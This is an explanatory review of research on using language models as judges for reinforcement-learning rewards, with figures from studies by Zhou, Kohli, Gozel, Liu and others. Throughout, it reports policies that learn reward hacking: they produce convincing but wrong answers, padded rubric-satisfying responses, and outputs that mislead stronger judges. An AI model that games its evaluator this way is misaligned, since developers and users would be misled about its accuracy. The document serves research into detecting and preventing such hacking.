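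*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) goes further and claims that a judge shown an answer without a reference scores its plausibility, not its correctness. If so, training a policy on the judge's verdicts should make its answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct.

### How far the score can depart from the truth

Zhou measures this with the judge–truth gap, which is the share of responses the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let a be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of correct responses it rejects. The judge's pass rate is then

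pass rate = a · (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) · FPR

and subtracting a leaves

gap = (1 − a) · FPR − a · FNR

Accepting wrong responses raises the share of responses the judge accepts, and rejecting correct ones lowers it, so the two kinds of error can cancel. If half the responses are correct and the judge misjudges a fifth of each half, it still accepts half of them, which matches the share that are correct even though a fifth of its verdicts are wrong.

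The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, in which case it equals 1 − a. It can therefore reach at most 0.8 for a policy that is right 20% of the time, and 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time. This bound holds because a pass rate can't exceed 1, so no experiment could violate it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. An experiment can measure how close training brings the gap to the bound.

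### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, using each model as both policy and judge. In the main experiment, which used the 4-billion-parameter model, Zhou turned off the policy's reasoning mode and required a fixed answer format so that the judge would see many wrong answers. These restrictions kept the policy's accuracy at 20.9%, although the same model solved 93% of the problems when it worked through them as a judge.

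In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The judge, instructed to grade strictly, scored every answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as accepted. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the policy on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Unlike GRPO, DPO learns from pairs collected in advance. A separate program checked final answers against the ground truth, but Zhou used its results only to measure accuracy.

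After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems, averaged over three runs, had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy had fallen from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between the two grew from 0.51 to 0.74, close to the maximum of about 0.8. More than two thirds of the final gap existed before training because the judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters ended with gaps of 0.53 to 0.64 on a test set of 128 problems.

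Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the policy's wrong answers from before and after training, because a judge trained along with the policy could have become more lenient. On the smaller test set, the original model accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The later wrong answers it accepted were neatly structured and shorter on average than the earlier ones it accepted, but their arithmetic was wrong.

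With the judge's verdicts as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. In a control experiment, Zhou kept the algorithm and the data the same but rewarded exact matches with the correct answer. Accuracy then rose by about 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the verdicts, not from DPO.

Zhou also gave the 4B policy's answers to judges that were not used in its training. The table shows each judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) and its discrimination (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate). A discrimination of zero means the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The figures come from one of the three runs.

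| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 0.313 → 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 0.360 → 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 0.377 → 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 0.207 → 0.051 |

The policy learned only from Qwen3-4B's verdicts, but its wrong answers became more convincing to every other judge too. Llama's false-positive rate rose the least, but adding its two figures shows that it also accepted fewer correct answers, 65% instead of 75%, so its verdicts also lost most of their value.

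An untrained judge's verdicts can still carry some information about correctness, so "plausibility, not correctness" is too strong a description. Before training, Qwen3-4B accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Training removed most of that information. Some judges start out much better. When Zhou had models judge programs, Qwen3-8B accepted about 95% of correct programs and only 26% of wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B could barely tell them apart, accepting 10% of correct programs and no wrong ones under a strict prompt, and 97% of correct programs and 92% of wrong ones under a more balanced prompt.

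A repeat of the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge gave less consistent results. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two runs, neither rate rose. The policy's answers grew longer in the three runs where both rates rose, but the accepted wrong answers in the Qwen3 experiment did not, so a developer could not rely on length as a warning sign.

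### Panels of judges

A panel of several judges can still accept many wrong answers. Zhou's panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B accepted an answer only if all three judges did. In the run shown in the table, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. The 55% was the lowest result of the three runs, which averaged 65%.

If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, they would all have accepted a wrong answer in 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47% of cases. The actual rate was 55%, so they tended to make mistakes on the same answers. Even without this tendency, the panel would have been unreliable because each judge accepted so many wrong answers.

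Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%. It also raised the false-positive rate of a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%.

Zhou explains this with a model in which a single quality, plausibility, drives every judge's verdict. A policy that makes its wrong answers more plausible then raises every judge's chance of accepting them. Requiring a majority or a unanimous vote can't reverse this, because extra votes to accept an answer never make the panel reject it. The proof assumes that the judges share one signal. A judge that could solve the problem would not fit the model, and adding one could help.

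Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges duplicate each other's mistakes. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common choice among 100 people served as the correct label. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes in a panel as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

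where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Some of the shared mistakes may be matters of interpretation, since people also disagree about many of these sentences. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when the task was to choose the better of two responses. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points, although that judge was identified with hindsight. A panel can still be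 better than its average member, which helps a developer who doesn't know which judge is best.

References can reduce shared errors more than extra judges do. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) altered a number or a name in each of a set of true factual claims. They had three small models judge the claims, first from memory and then with a trusted reference. The main comparison used only altered claims that GPT-4o could recognize as false. Without a reference, the judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with altered numbers, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent, and 3.1% of those with altered names, about 18 times the expected rate. With the reference, they never unanimously accepted a false claim.

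The references directly contradicted the altered claims, so this was an easy test. Zhou and Lin also tested the judges on 190 false scientific claims whose references had been written separately. Giving the judges these references reduced the number of false claims that all three accepted from 10 to zero.

For claims that contradicted themselves, however, references made the judges less accurate. A majority of the judges accepted about 1% of these claims without a reference and 14% with one. The judges may have checked the claims against the reference and overlooked the internal contradiction. A poor reference can also lead judges to reject true claims. When Zhou and Lin used a simple search program to find references for the scientific claims that the panel had accepted, the share of false claims accepted fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from about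 60% to 30%.

### Making the judge answer first

When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem before scoring the response, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. A small change in procedure, called commit-first judging, worked much better. The judge must write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and it accepts the response only if the two answers match. This lowered Qwen3-4B's false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the response throughout.

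In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the response. With this method, Qwen3-4B accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones on the full test set. Its false-positive rate was nearly the same before and after the policy's training.

The judge's own accuracy limits this error. If it reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong response only when it makes the same mistake itself. Therefore

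FPR ≤ 1 − s

where s is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong. With 93% accuracy, the false-positive rate can be at most 7%. The measured rate was lower still, because a wrong judge and a wrong policy often give different wrong answers.

Zhou also uses the bound as a test of independence. A judge that was only told to solve the problem accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, far above 7%, so the response must have influenced its answer if it solved the problem at all. It may not have solved the problem. Zhou limited the ordinary judge to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved problems blind in the Gemma experiment had its reasoning mode on and could use 2,048. At least in that experiment, some of the improvement may have come from being able to reason for longer.

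Zhou then used the blind judge's verdicts as the reward for the Qwen3-4B policy. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat. With Gemma as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind judge, the gap stayed near zero in all three runs. One of these runs used a seed that had shown no inflation under the ordinary judge either, so it adds little evidence.

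Commit-first judging can backfire when the judge can't solve the problem. Zhou tested this on code, without any training, by generating 16 programs for each of 120 problems and selecting one that the judge accepted. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 as an ordinary judge, the pass rate of the selected programs exceeded their true success rate by 0.588. When the judge had to sketch its own solution first, the gap grew to 0.637, because most of its solutions were wrong. With Qwen3-8B, sketching a solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227. The 1 − s bound doesn't strictly apply here, since two correct programs can look different and the judge still has to decide whether they are equivalent.

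In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) found the same weakness with much stronger models. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, had Claude Sonnet 5 write short Python functions and Claude Opus 4.8 judge them. Half of each function's score came from the judge and half from a set of visible tests. In each of 12 rounds, a search program generated eight functions and kept the two with the highest scores as the starting point for the next round. Hidden tests measured whether the functions were correct.

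On the first task, merging overlapping intervals, 90 of 96 functions in one run and 93 in the other scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning function joined intervals such as 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The judge cited the line responsible as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge first committed to its own solution, which was correct, no function in either run scored at least 0.8 and failed the hidden tests.

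On the second task, which was to read durations written as text, commit-first judging increased the number of these functions from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. The judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations. In one run, the functions ended with the same hidden-test score as the judge's solution, 0.667. The other two tasks were so easy that no gap appeared with either method.

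Gozel recommends asking a judge to solve a few tasks before relying on it. On the interval task, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, succeeded in all three attempts, while Opus 4.8 succeeded in one. As an ordinary judge, Haiku also gave high scores to only four of 96 faulty functions. So a larger model is not always the better judge for a particular task. But if Opus 4.8 solves the interval task only a third of the time, it could easily have committed to a wrong solution there too, and its perfect result in judging that task was probably due in part to luck.

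### A reference the judge makes for itself

A judge that commits to an answer is still reference-free in the sense that it receives no outside information about the right answer. But it then treats its own answer as correct and checks whether the response agrees with it, as it would with a ground-truth reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) calls this "self-reference" and labels the answer as a reference in the judge's prompt.

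The errors also resemble those of a judge with a faulty ground-truth reference. If the judge takes 12 as the answer to a problem whose correct answer is 14, it rejects every response that gives 14 and accepts any that gives 12. A policy trained on these verdicts learns to give the wrong answer. Gozel's second task shows the same effect in a search over programs.

Misprints in an answer key are unrelated to the policy's weaknesses, but a judge is more likely to err on problems that are hard for language models, where the policy may make the same mistake. Zhou acknowledges that commit-first rewards work best when the judge's and policy's errors are largely independent. The main experiment made independent errors more likely, because the policy answered with its reasoning turned off and the judge could solve most of the problems. A policy and judge of equal ability, both reasoning at length,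 might share more wrong answers.

A developer can also have a stronger model write the reference. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the methods it compares. The reference can thus come from an expert, another model or the judge itself, and what matters most is how often it is right. The answer a judge commits to is best understood as a ground-truth reference whose reliability depends on the judge.

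When comparing judges with and without references, it matters that a reference can help in two ways. It gives the judge information it may lack, and it provides a definite answer to compare the response with. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-4B could solve most problems but still accepted most wrong answers until it had to commit to its own answer. A reference would have helped there mainly by allowing the comparison. On problems the judge can't solve, it also needs the information in the reference.

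Having the judge write something down first doesn't always help. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 choose between pairs of responses. In one version, the judge first recorded its criteria and evidence, then chose in a separate step from those notes alone. Its agreement with human preferences was 4 to 6 points lower than when it recorded the evidence and chose in one step, probably because the notes left out details that mattered. In Zhou's method, by contrast, the verdict depends only on the final answer, which the judge can compare exactly.

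### Where the gap is smaller

The large gaps in Zhou's study come mostly from grade-school problems that the policy had to answer without reasoning. When Qwen3-4B could reason, its accuracy on a related set of problems was 84% before training, and the gap afterwards was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model answered 89% correctly and the gap was −0.041. Harder problems do not necessarily produce a large gap. On difficult competition problems, the model's accuracy was 64% and the gap before training was 0.086, well below the maximum of 0.36.

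The judge's leniency matters as well as the policy's accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B as both policy and judge, the judge accepted only 13% of the policy's wrong answers before training, and training had a weaker effect. Zhou therefore estimates the risk in advance by multiplying the share of wrong answers by the judge's false-positive rate. The risk still matters for GRPO because training needs prompts that the policy sometimes fails.

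Zhou trained only with DPO, so the results do not show how quickly a policy would exploit the judge when every update uses new responses. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence from GRPO. They trained three models on 7,500 competition problems, and one of the rewards they tested was the verdict of a language model that had no ground-truth answers. This judge accepted 96.1% of correct responses, but about a quarter of the responses it accepted were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a test set of competition problems, rose from 49.2% to 72.3% with the judge's rewards and to 75.1% with ground-truth rewards.

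Accuracy fluctuated during training with the judge but did not collapse, so a reference-free judge can make many mistakes and still teach a policy something useful. The policies could reason and many of their answers were correct, so the possible gap was smaller than in Zhou's main experiment.

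## References for tasks with no single correct answer

Many prompts have no single correct answer, such as when a user wants a wedding toast, advice about a difficult colleague, or company at the end of a bad day. Very different responses could all be good, so a judge can't tell whether a response is good just by checking whether it agrees with a reference. An example of a good response can still set a level of quality for the policy to beat, supply facts that the judge lacks, or give a developer material for writing criteria.

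### A fixed response to beat

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a companion chatbot, built on Qwen3-32B, by comparing its replies with references. For each conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replies and graded their empathy from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those graded 3 as references. During training, a judge read the conversation, reasoned about what that user needed, and compared the chatbot's reply with the reference. The reward was 1 if the judge found the chatbot's reply better and 0 otherwise.

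A middling reference makes it more likely that replies in a group will earn different rewards. If the policy always or never beat the reference, every reply would earn the same reward and there would be no training signal. The researchers also discarded conversations in which the policy already beat the reference consistently. Other developers, including ByteDance, use the best of several samples as the reference.

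To test whether the reference helped, the researchers used a different reward model, WorldPM-72B, a scalar model that can score a reply with or without a reference. When its raw score was the reward, reward hacking began after about 3,000 training samples, with rewards and reply lengths rising sharply together. When the reward was instead the estimated probability that the reply was better than a reference, hacking still occurred but began later, after about 4,000 samples. The researchers report no comparable test of their generative judge without a reference.

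The benefit may have been limited because GRPO ignores the overall level of the scores. A reference therefore matters only if the developer converts the difference between a reply's score and the reference's into something else, such as a probability or a win. Suppose a scalar model scores the reference 0 and four replies 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the last reply gets its 6 mainly because it is very long. The probability that a reply beats the reference is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores.

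| Reply's score | Advantage from the score | Probability of beating the reference | Advantage from the probability | Advantage from a win or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.07 | 0.73 | −1.58 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.53 | 0.88 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.95 | +0.61 | 0 |
| 6 | +1.60 | 0.998 | +1.06 | 0 |

The probability flattens out above the reference, so the long reply gains less from its extra length, but it still has the largest advantage. With a win-or-loss reward, all four replies win and get the same reward, so the policy isn't rewarded for writing even longer ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that, with WorldPM, binary rewards delayed hacking compared with continuous ones. But with binary rewards, a reply that narrowly loses to the reference gets the same reward as a terrible one.

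Training with the generative judge was steadier, with no sudden jump in reward. But WorldPM had scored slightly higher on a fixed test, choosing the preferred reply in 98.0% of cases compared with 93.3% for the generative judge, although the generative judge had to be right with the replies in both orders. The steadier training can't be credited to the reference alone, because the run with the generative judge also used binary rewards and a second judge that rewarded replies for sounding human.

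The finished chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the original Qwen3-32B succeeded in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored these conversations, had also written the references and much of the judge's training data, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's preferences.

### Showing the judge a good response

A judge can also use a reference when comparing two responses. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this with 11 open models as judges on five sets of response pairs labeled with human preferences. A stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote the references. With these references and detailed instructions for using them, the judges matched the human preferences 79.1% of the time, 6.8 percentage points more than with a standard prompt without a reference.

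Part of that gain came from better instructions. The researchers' reference-free prompt reached 73.7%, and the reference added the other 5.4 points. An older prompt that included GPT-4o's references but gave little guidance on how to use them reached only 74.0%. In the new prompt, the researchers told the judge to check facts against the reference and to mark down material that went beyond it. Another prompt, which only had the judge pick the response more like the reference, reached 77.7%, so resemblance to a GPT-4o response was a fairly good guide to what people preferred on these datasets.

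Weaker judges generally gained more from a reference. Compared with the researchers' reference-free prompt, adding the reference raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 72.3% to 77.5%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen2.5-14B became slightly less accurate. This pattern is consistent with the reference mainly supplying knowledge that the larger models already had.

Shi and colleagues then used the judges for training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 prompts, at a cost of about $40, and the researchers trained two policies to imitate them. Each policy then wrote five responses to every prompt and judged all ten pairs itself. The researchers used its best and worst responses to each prompt as a pair for DPO. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model compares the policy's responses with those of another model.

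| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the references only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO on word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO with a reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then DPO with a reference-based judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
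| Imitation, then DPO with a scalar reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The reference-based judge improved on the reference-free one by 2.3 to 5.6 points. The smallest gain is about the size of the margin of error. Every policy in the table had already learned to imitate the references, so the difference between the third and fourth rows measures only the effect of giving the judge a reference. Most of the improvement over imitation came from DPO with the policy as its own judge, which worked well even without a reference.

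References from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, also improved the Llama policy, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. With DeepSeek-V3's references, both policies improved substantially in coding and mathematics, but Qwen improved less on creative tasks. The judge can check code against the solution in a reference, whereas a reference for a poem shows only one way to write it. The policies had little opportunity to exploit the judge because the researchers collected all the verdicts before DPO began.

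### Turning the reference into checks

Ordinary word overlap did poorly in that comparison. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective method, RLVRR. Before training, GPT-4o-mini reads a reference response, lists the key points that an answer should cover, and picks a few keywords for each. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. GPT-4o-mini also writes short programs that check the style of a response, such as its length and formatting. The method needs no judge during training, because code computes a content score and a style score and averages them.

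For each key point, the code lists the keywords in the order in which they occur in the reference and in the response. The content score is the average over key points of

length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer list

where a common subsequence is a series of keywords that occurs in the same order in both lists, possibly with others in between. Suppose the prompt asks how to treat a sprained ankle and the keywords are "rest, ice, compression, elevation". A response that mentions ice, rest and elevation, in that order, has a longest common subsequence of two and scores 2/4. A response that repeats the full list three times scores 4/12, because the longer list now has 12 entries.

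That penalty for repetition is important. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the formula with the share of keywords present anywhere in the response, the policy learned to write very long responses to include more of them. Its average score on five open-ended benchmarks was 17.8, compared with 31.1 under the original formula and 18.1 with no content score.

The original formula has weaknesses too. It penalizes a change of order even where order doesn't matter, and it can credit a response for containing the word "ice" even if the response warns against using ice. Because the score depends on matching the reference, a response can't earn extra credit for being better than the reference. The method treats the reference's key points much like a ground-truth answer, although other good responses might make different points. The researchers tried to allow for this by using three references per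 prompt and taking the best match for each key point. With a single reference, the average fell only from 31.1 to 30.7.

The policy that scored 31.1 started from Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 9.6 before training. Training the same starting model with a scalar reward model brought it to 28.8, and training it with GPT-4o-mini as a checklist judge brought it to 28.3. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, RLVRR scored 39.8, the scalar reward model 37.3 and the checklist judge 37.2. Compared with random rewards, RLVRR added 0.7% to the time of each training step, while the checklist judge added 6%.

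### Rewarding the probability of the reference

VeriFree and RLPR, two methods from 2025, also use a reference without a judge. The policy reasons about the prompt, and the software then computes the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning:

r = P(y_ref | x, z)

where x is the prompt, z is the policy's reasoning and y_ref is the reference. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely earns a higher reward. Persuasive wording can't sway a judge, because there is none.

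Jiang and colleagues point out that both methods were tested on short answers, of about ten words. Long answers make probabilities harder to use. If the policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to every token, the probability of a ten-token reference is 0.35, but that of a 200-token reference is less than one in a billion. Averaging the token probabilities avoids such tiny numbers. But in a long response, the average depends largely on phrasing, which the reasoning does little to determine. The policy could reason its way to excellent advice and still assign a low probability to the reference's wording.

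Jiang and colleagues tried RLPR on open-ended prompts. It reached 27.5 with the smaller Qwen model and 36.7 with the larger one. Both scores were slightly below those of the scalar reward model but far above those of the starting models, so the probability of a long reference contains a useful signal. However, RLPR competes with the researchers' own method, and they may not have found the best settings for it.

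### Criteria with a reference behind them

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, usually with weights. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give a single score.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write rubrics from reference answers. In one example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150. The rubric therefore requires the correct formula and a recommendation of about 150, with further credit for explaining why a partial correction is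 safer. A judge can apply these criteria without working out the right dose, because the rubric contains it. Without the reference, the model writing the rubric would have to work out the dose itself.

The researchers compared several rewards on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,500 prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested the policies on another 1,000 prompts.

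| Reward during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference raised the score by 7.8 points when the judge gave a plain rating and by 3.9 when it used a rubric. A rubric written without a reference did about as well as a plain rating with one, with a difference of 0.3 points. Gunjal and colleagues call the rubric significantly better, but their table gives no margin of error. A more capable rubric writer can partly make up for a missing reference. In another comparison, rubrics written without references led to a score of 34.2% when GPT-4o wrote them and 32.4% when o3-mini did.

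These results probably overstate the benefit of rubrics. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so policies trained on rubrics had been optimized for a similar form of grading. GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing, so a policy could have raised its test score by exploiting the same grading mistakes that had earned it rewards in training.

### How policies exploit rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that GPT-4o-mini's mistakes as a judge are a serious problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria for which the judge had just started giving the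 policy credit were rejected by all three stronger models.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on the medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on the science prompts. By the end, most of the policy's apparent new successes were false. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini to a similar degree. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) also reports that the choice of judge affects the trained policy when the rubric stays the same.

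Policies learn to exploit some of a judge's flaws faster than others, and some they don't learn to exploit at all. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers give a judge a known bias and see whether the policy learns to exploit it. According to *Checking the Checkers*, which surveys experiments with such injected biases, policies exploited six of eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps. They took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task.

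Scoring every response with a panel of three frontier models is expensive, so the researchers who compared GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising almost to the end of training, so they would not have shown when to stop.

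Even an accurate judge can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. The same panel compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to its starting model. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

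The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. The policy could therefore score well with long responses full of claims, even if some were wrong. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and they trained only one policy in each condition. Adding criteria for mistakes to avoid may not be enough. In an earlier experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics with and without such criteria both led to a score of 37.2%, perhaps because the model writing the rubrics could not predict which mistakes the policy would make.

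The hacking study took its rubrics from a collection whose developers had generated them from reference responses, but this evidently did not prevent the hacking. A good reference has no padding or false claims, but a rubric writer who lists what it contains can easily overlook what it leaves out. The panel noticed padding and false claims when it compared whole responses, which suggests that a developer could combine a rubric with a comparison against a reference. The study did not try this combination as a training reward.

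### Training with no reference at all

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) studied judges that score open-ended responses without a reference. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores, from 0 to 9, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to match them. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores.

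The researchers then trained three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using the smaller judges for the rewards and GPT-OSS-120B for the evaluation. The table compares some of the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, where 100 means perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the trained policies |
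|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without GPT-OSS-120B's examples | 86.0 | Never high |
| Qwen3-8B, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
| Qwen3-8B, about 980 tokens of reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up hacking the reward at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. With larger judges, the GPT-OSS-120B scores peaked higher and fell later. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the hacking.

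The judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B predicted training results poorly. The non-reasoning judge with rubrics agreed with it slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained with the non-reasoning judge still failed. The researchers measured agreement on responses from other models, which were unlike what the policies wrote after hundreds of updates.

Policies trained with the reasoning judges still learned to hack the reward, but this was harder to notice because their scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising too. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the high scores came from outputs that misled this stronger judge. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which the researchers used as the judge on a separate public benchmark.

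### What a reference could have prevented

Liu and colleagues did not test a judge with a reference response, but their other experiments suggest that comparing responses with even a good reference would probably not have stopped the policy from misleading the judge. In one version of the study, the judge compared the policy's responses with each other instead of scoring them individually, and the trained policy again earned high scores with misleading outputs. On the public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from another model, much as the Echo-N1 judge compared replies with a fixed reference, and the misleading outputs often won.

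More detailed guidance might have helped. Shi and colleagues told the judge to check each response against the reference and to mark down extra material, which gives the judge a specific reason to reject a response that lacks the content the user wanted. But the judge has to follow these instructions while reading text that the policy has learned to make misleading. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* found that judges sometimes accept a response that contains no answer, even when they are given the correct answer for comparison.

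The Meta and Yale study only partly tests grading by criteria. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the rubrics from the prompt and general grading rules, without a reference answer, and the researchers gave them only to non-reasoning judges. Rubrics based on references would have contained more facts for the judge to check. But the experiments with GPT-4o-mini show that a weak judge will give a policy credit for facts missing from its answer.

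RLVRR and the likelihood methods would have removed this danger, because they use no judge during training. A response without the reference's keywords gets a low content score, however convincing the rest of it is. The policy could still have learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring code, as it did when Jiang and colleagues counted keywords without penalizing repetition.

A reference used only in training would also have left the evaluation unprotected. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 gave the misleading outputs high scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that training had gone well. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the outputs and found the same strategy throughout the 100 they inspected.

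## How a judge's errors change what is learned

A judge that accepts or rejects responses can make two kinds of mistake, and a short calculation shows how much they weaken training. Suppose a fraction p of the policy's responses are correct. The judge accepts correct responses at a rate T and wrong ones at a rate F. An accepted response earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, so the pass rate is also the average reward:

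a = pT + (1 − p)F

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is √(a(1 − a)). Correct responses earn T on average, so their mean advantage is (T − a)/√(a(1 − a)). Wrong responses earn F on average, so theirs is (F − a)/√(a(1 − a)). The difference between the two is

(T − F) / √(a(1 − a))

This difference measures how strongly an update favors correct responses over wrong ones. It is exact only for large groups, because the average and standard deviation of a small group vary by chance.

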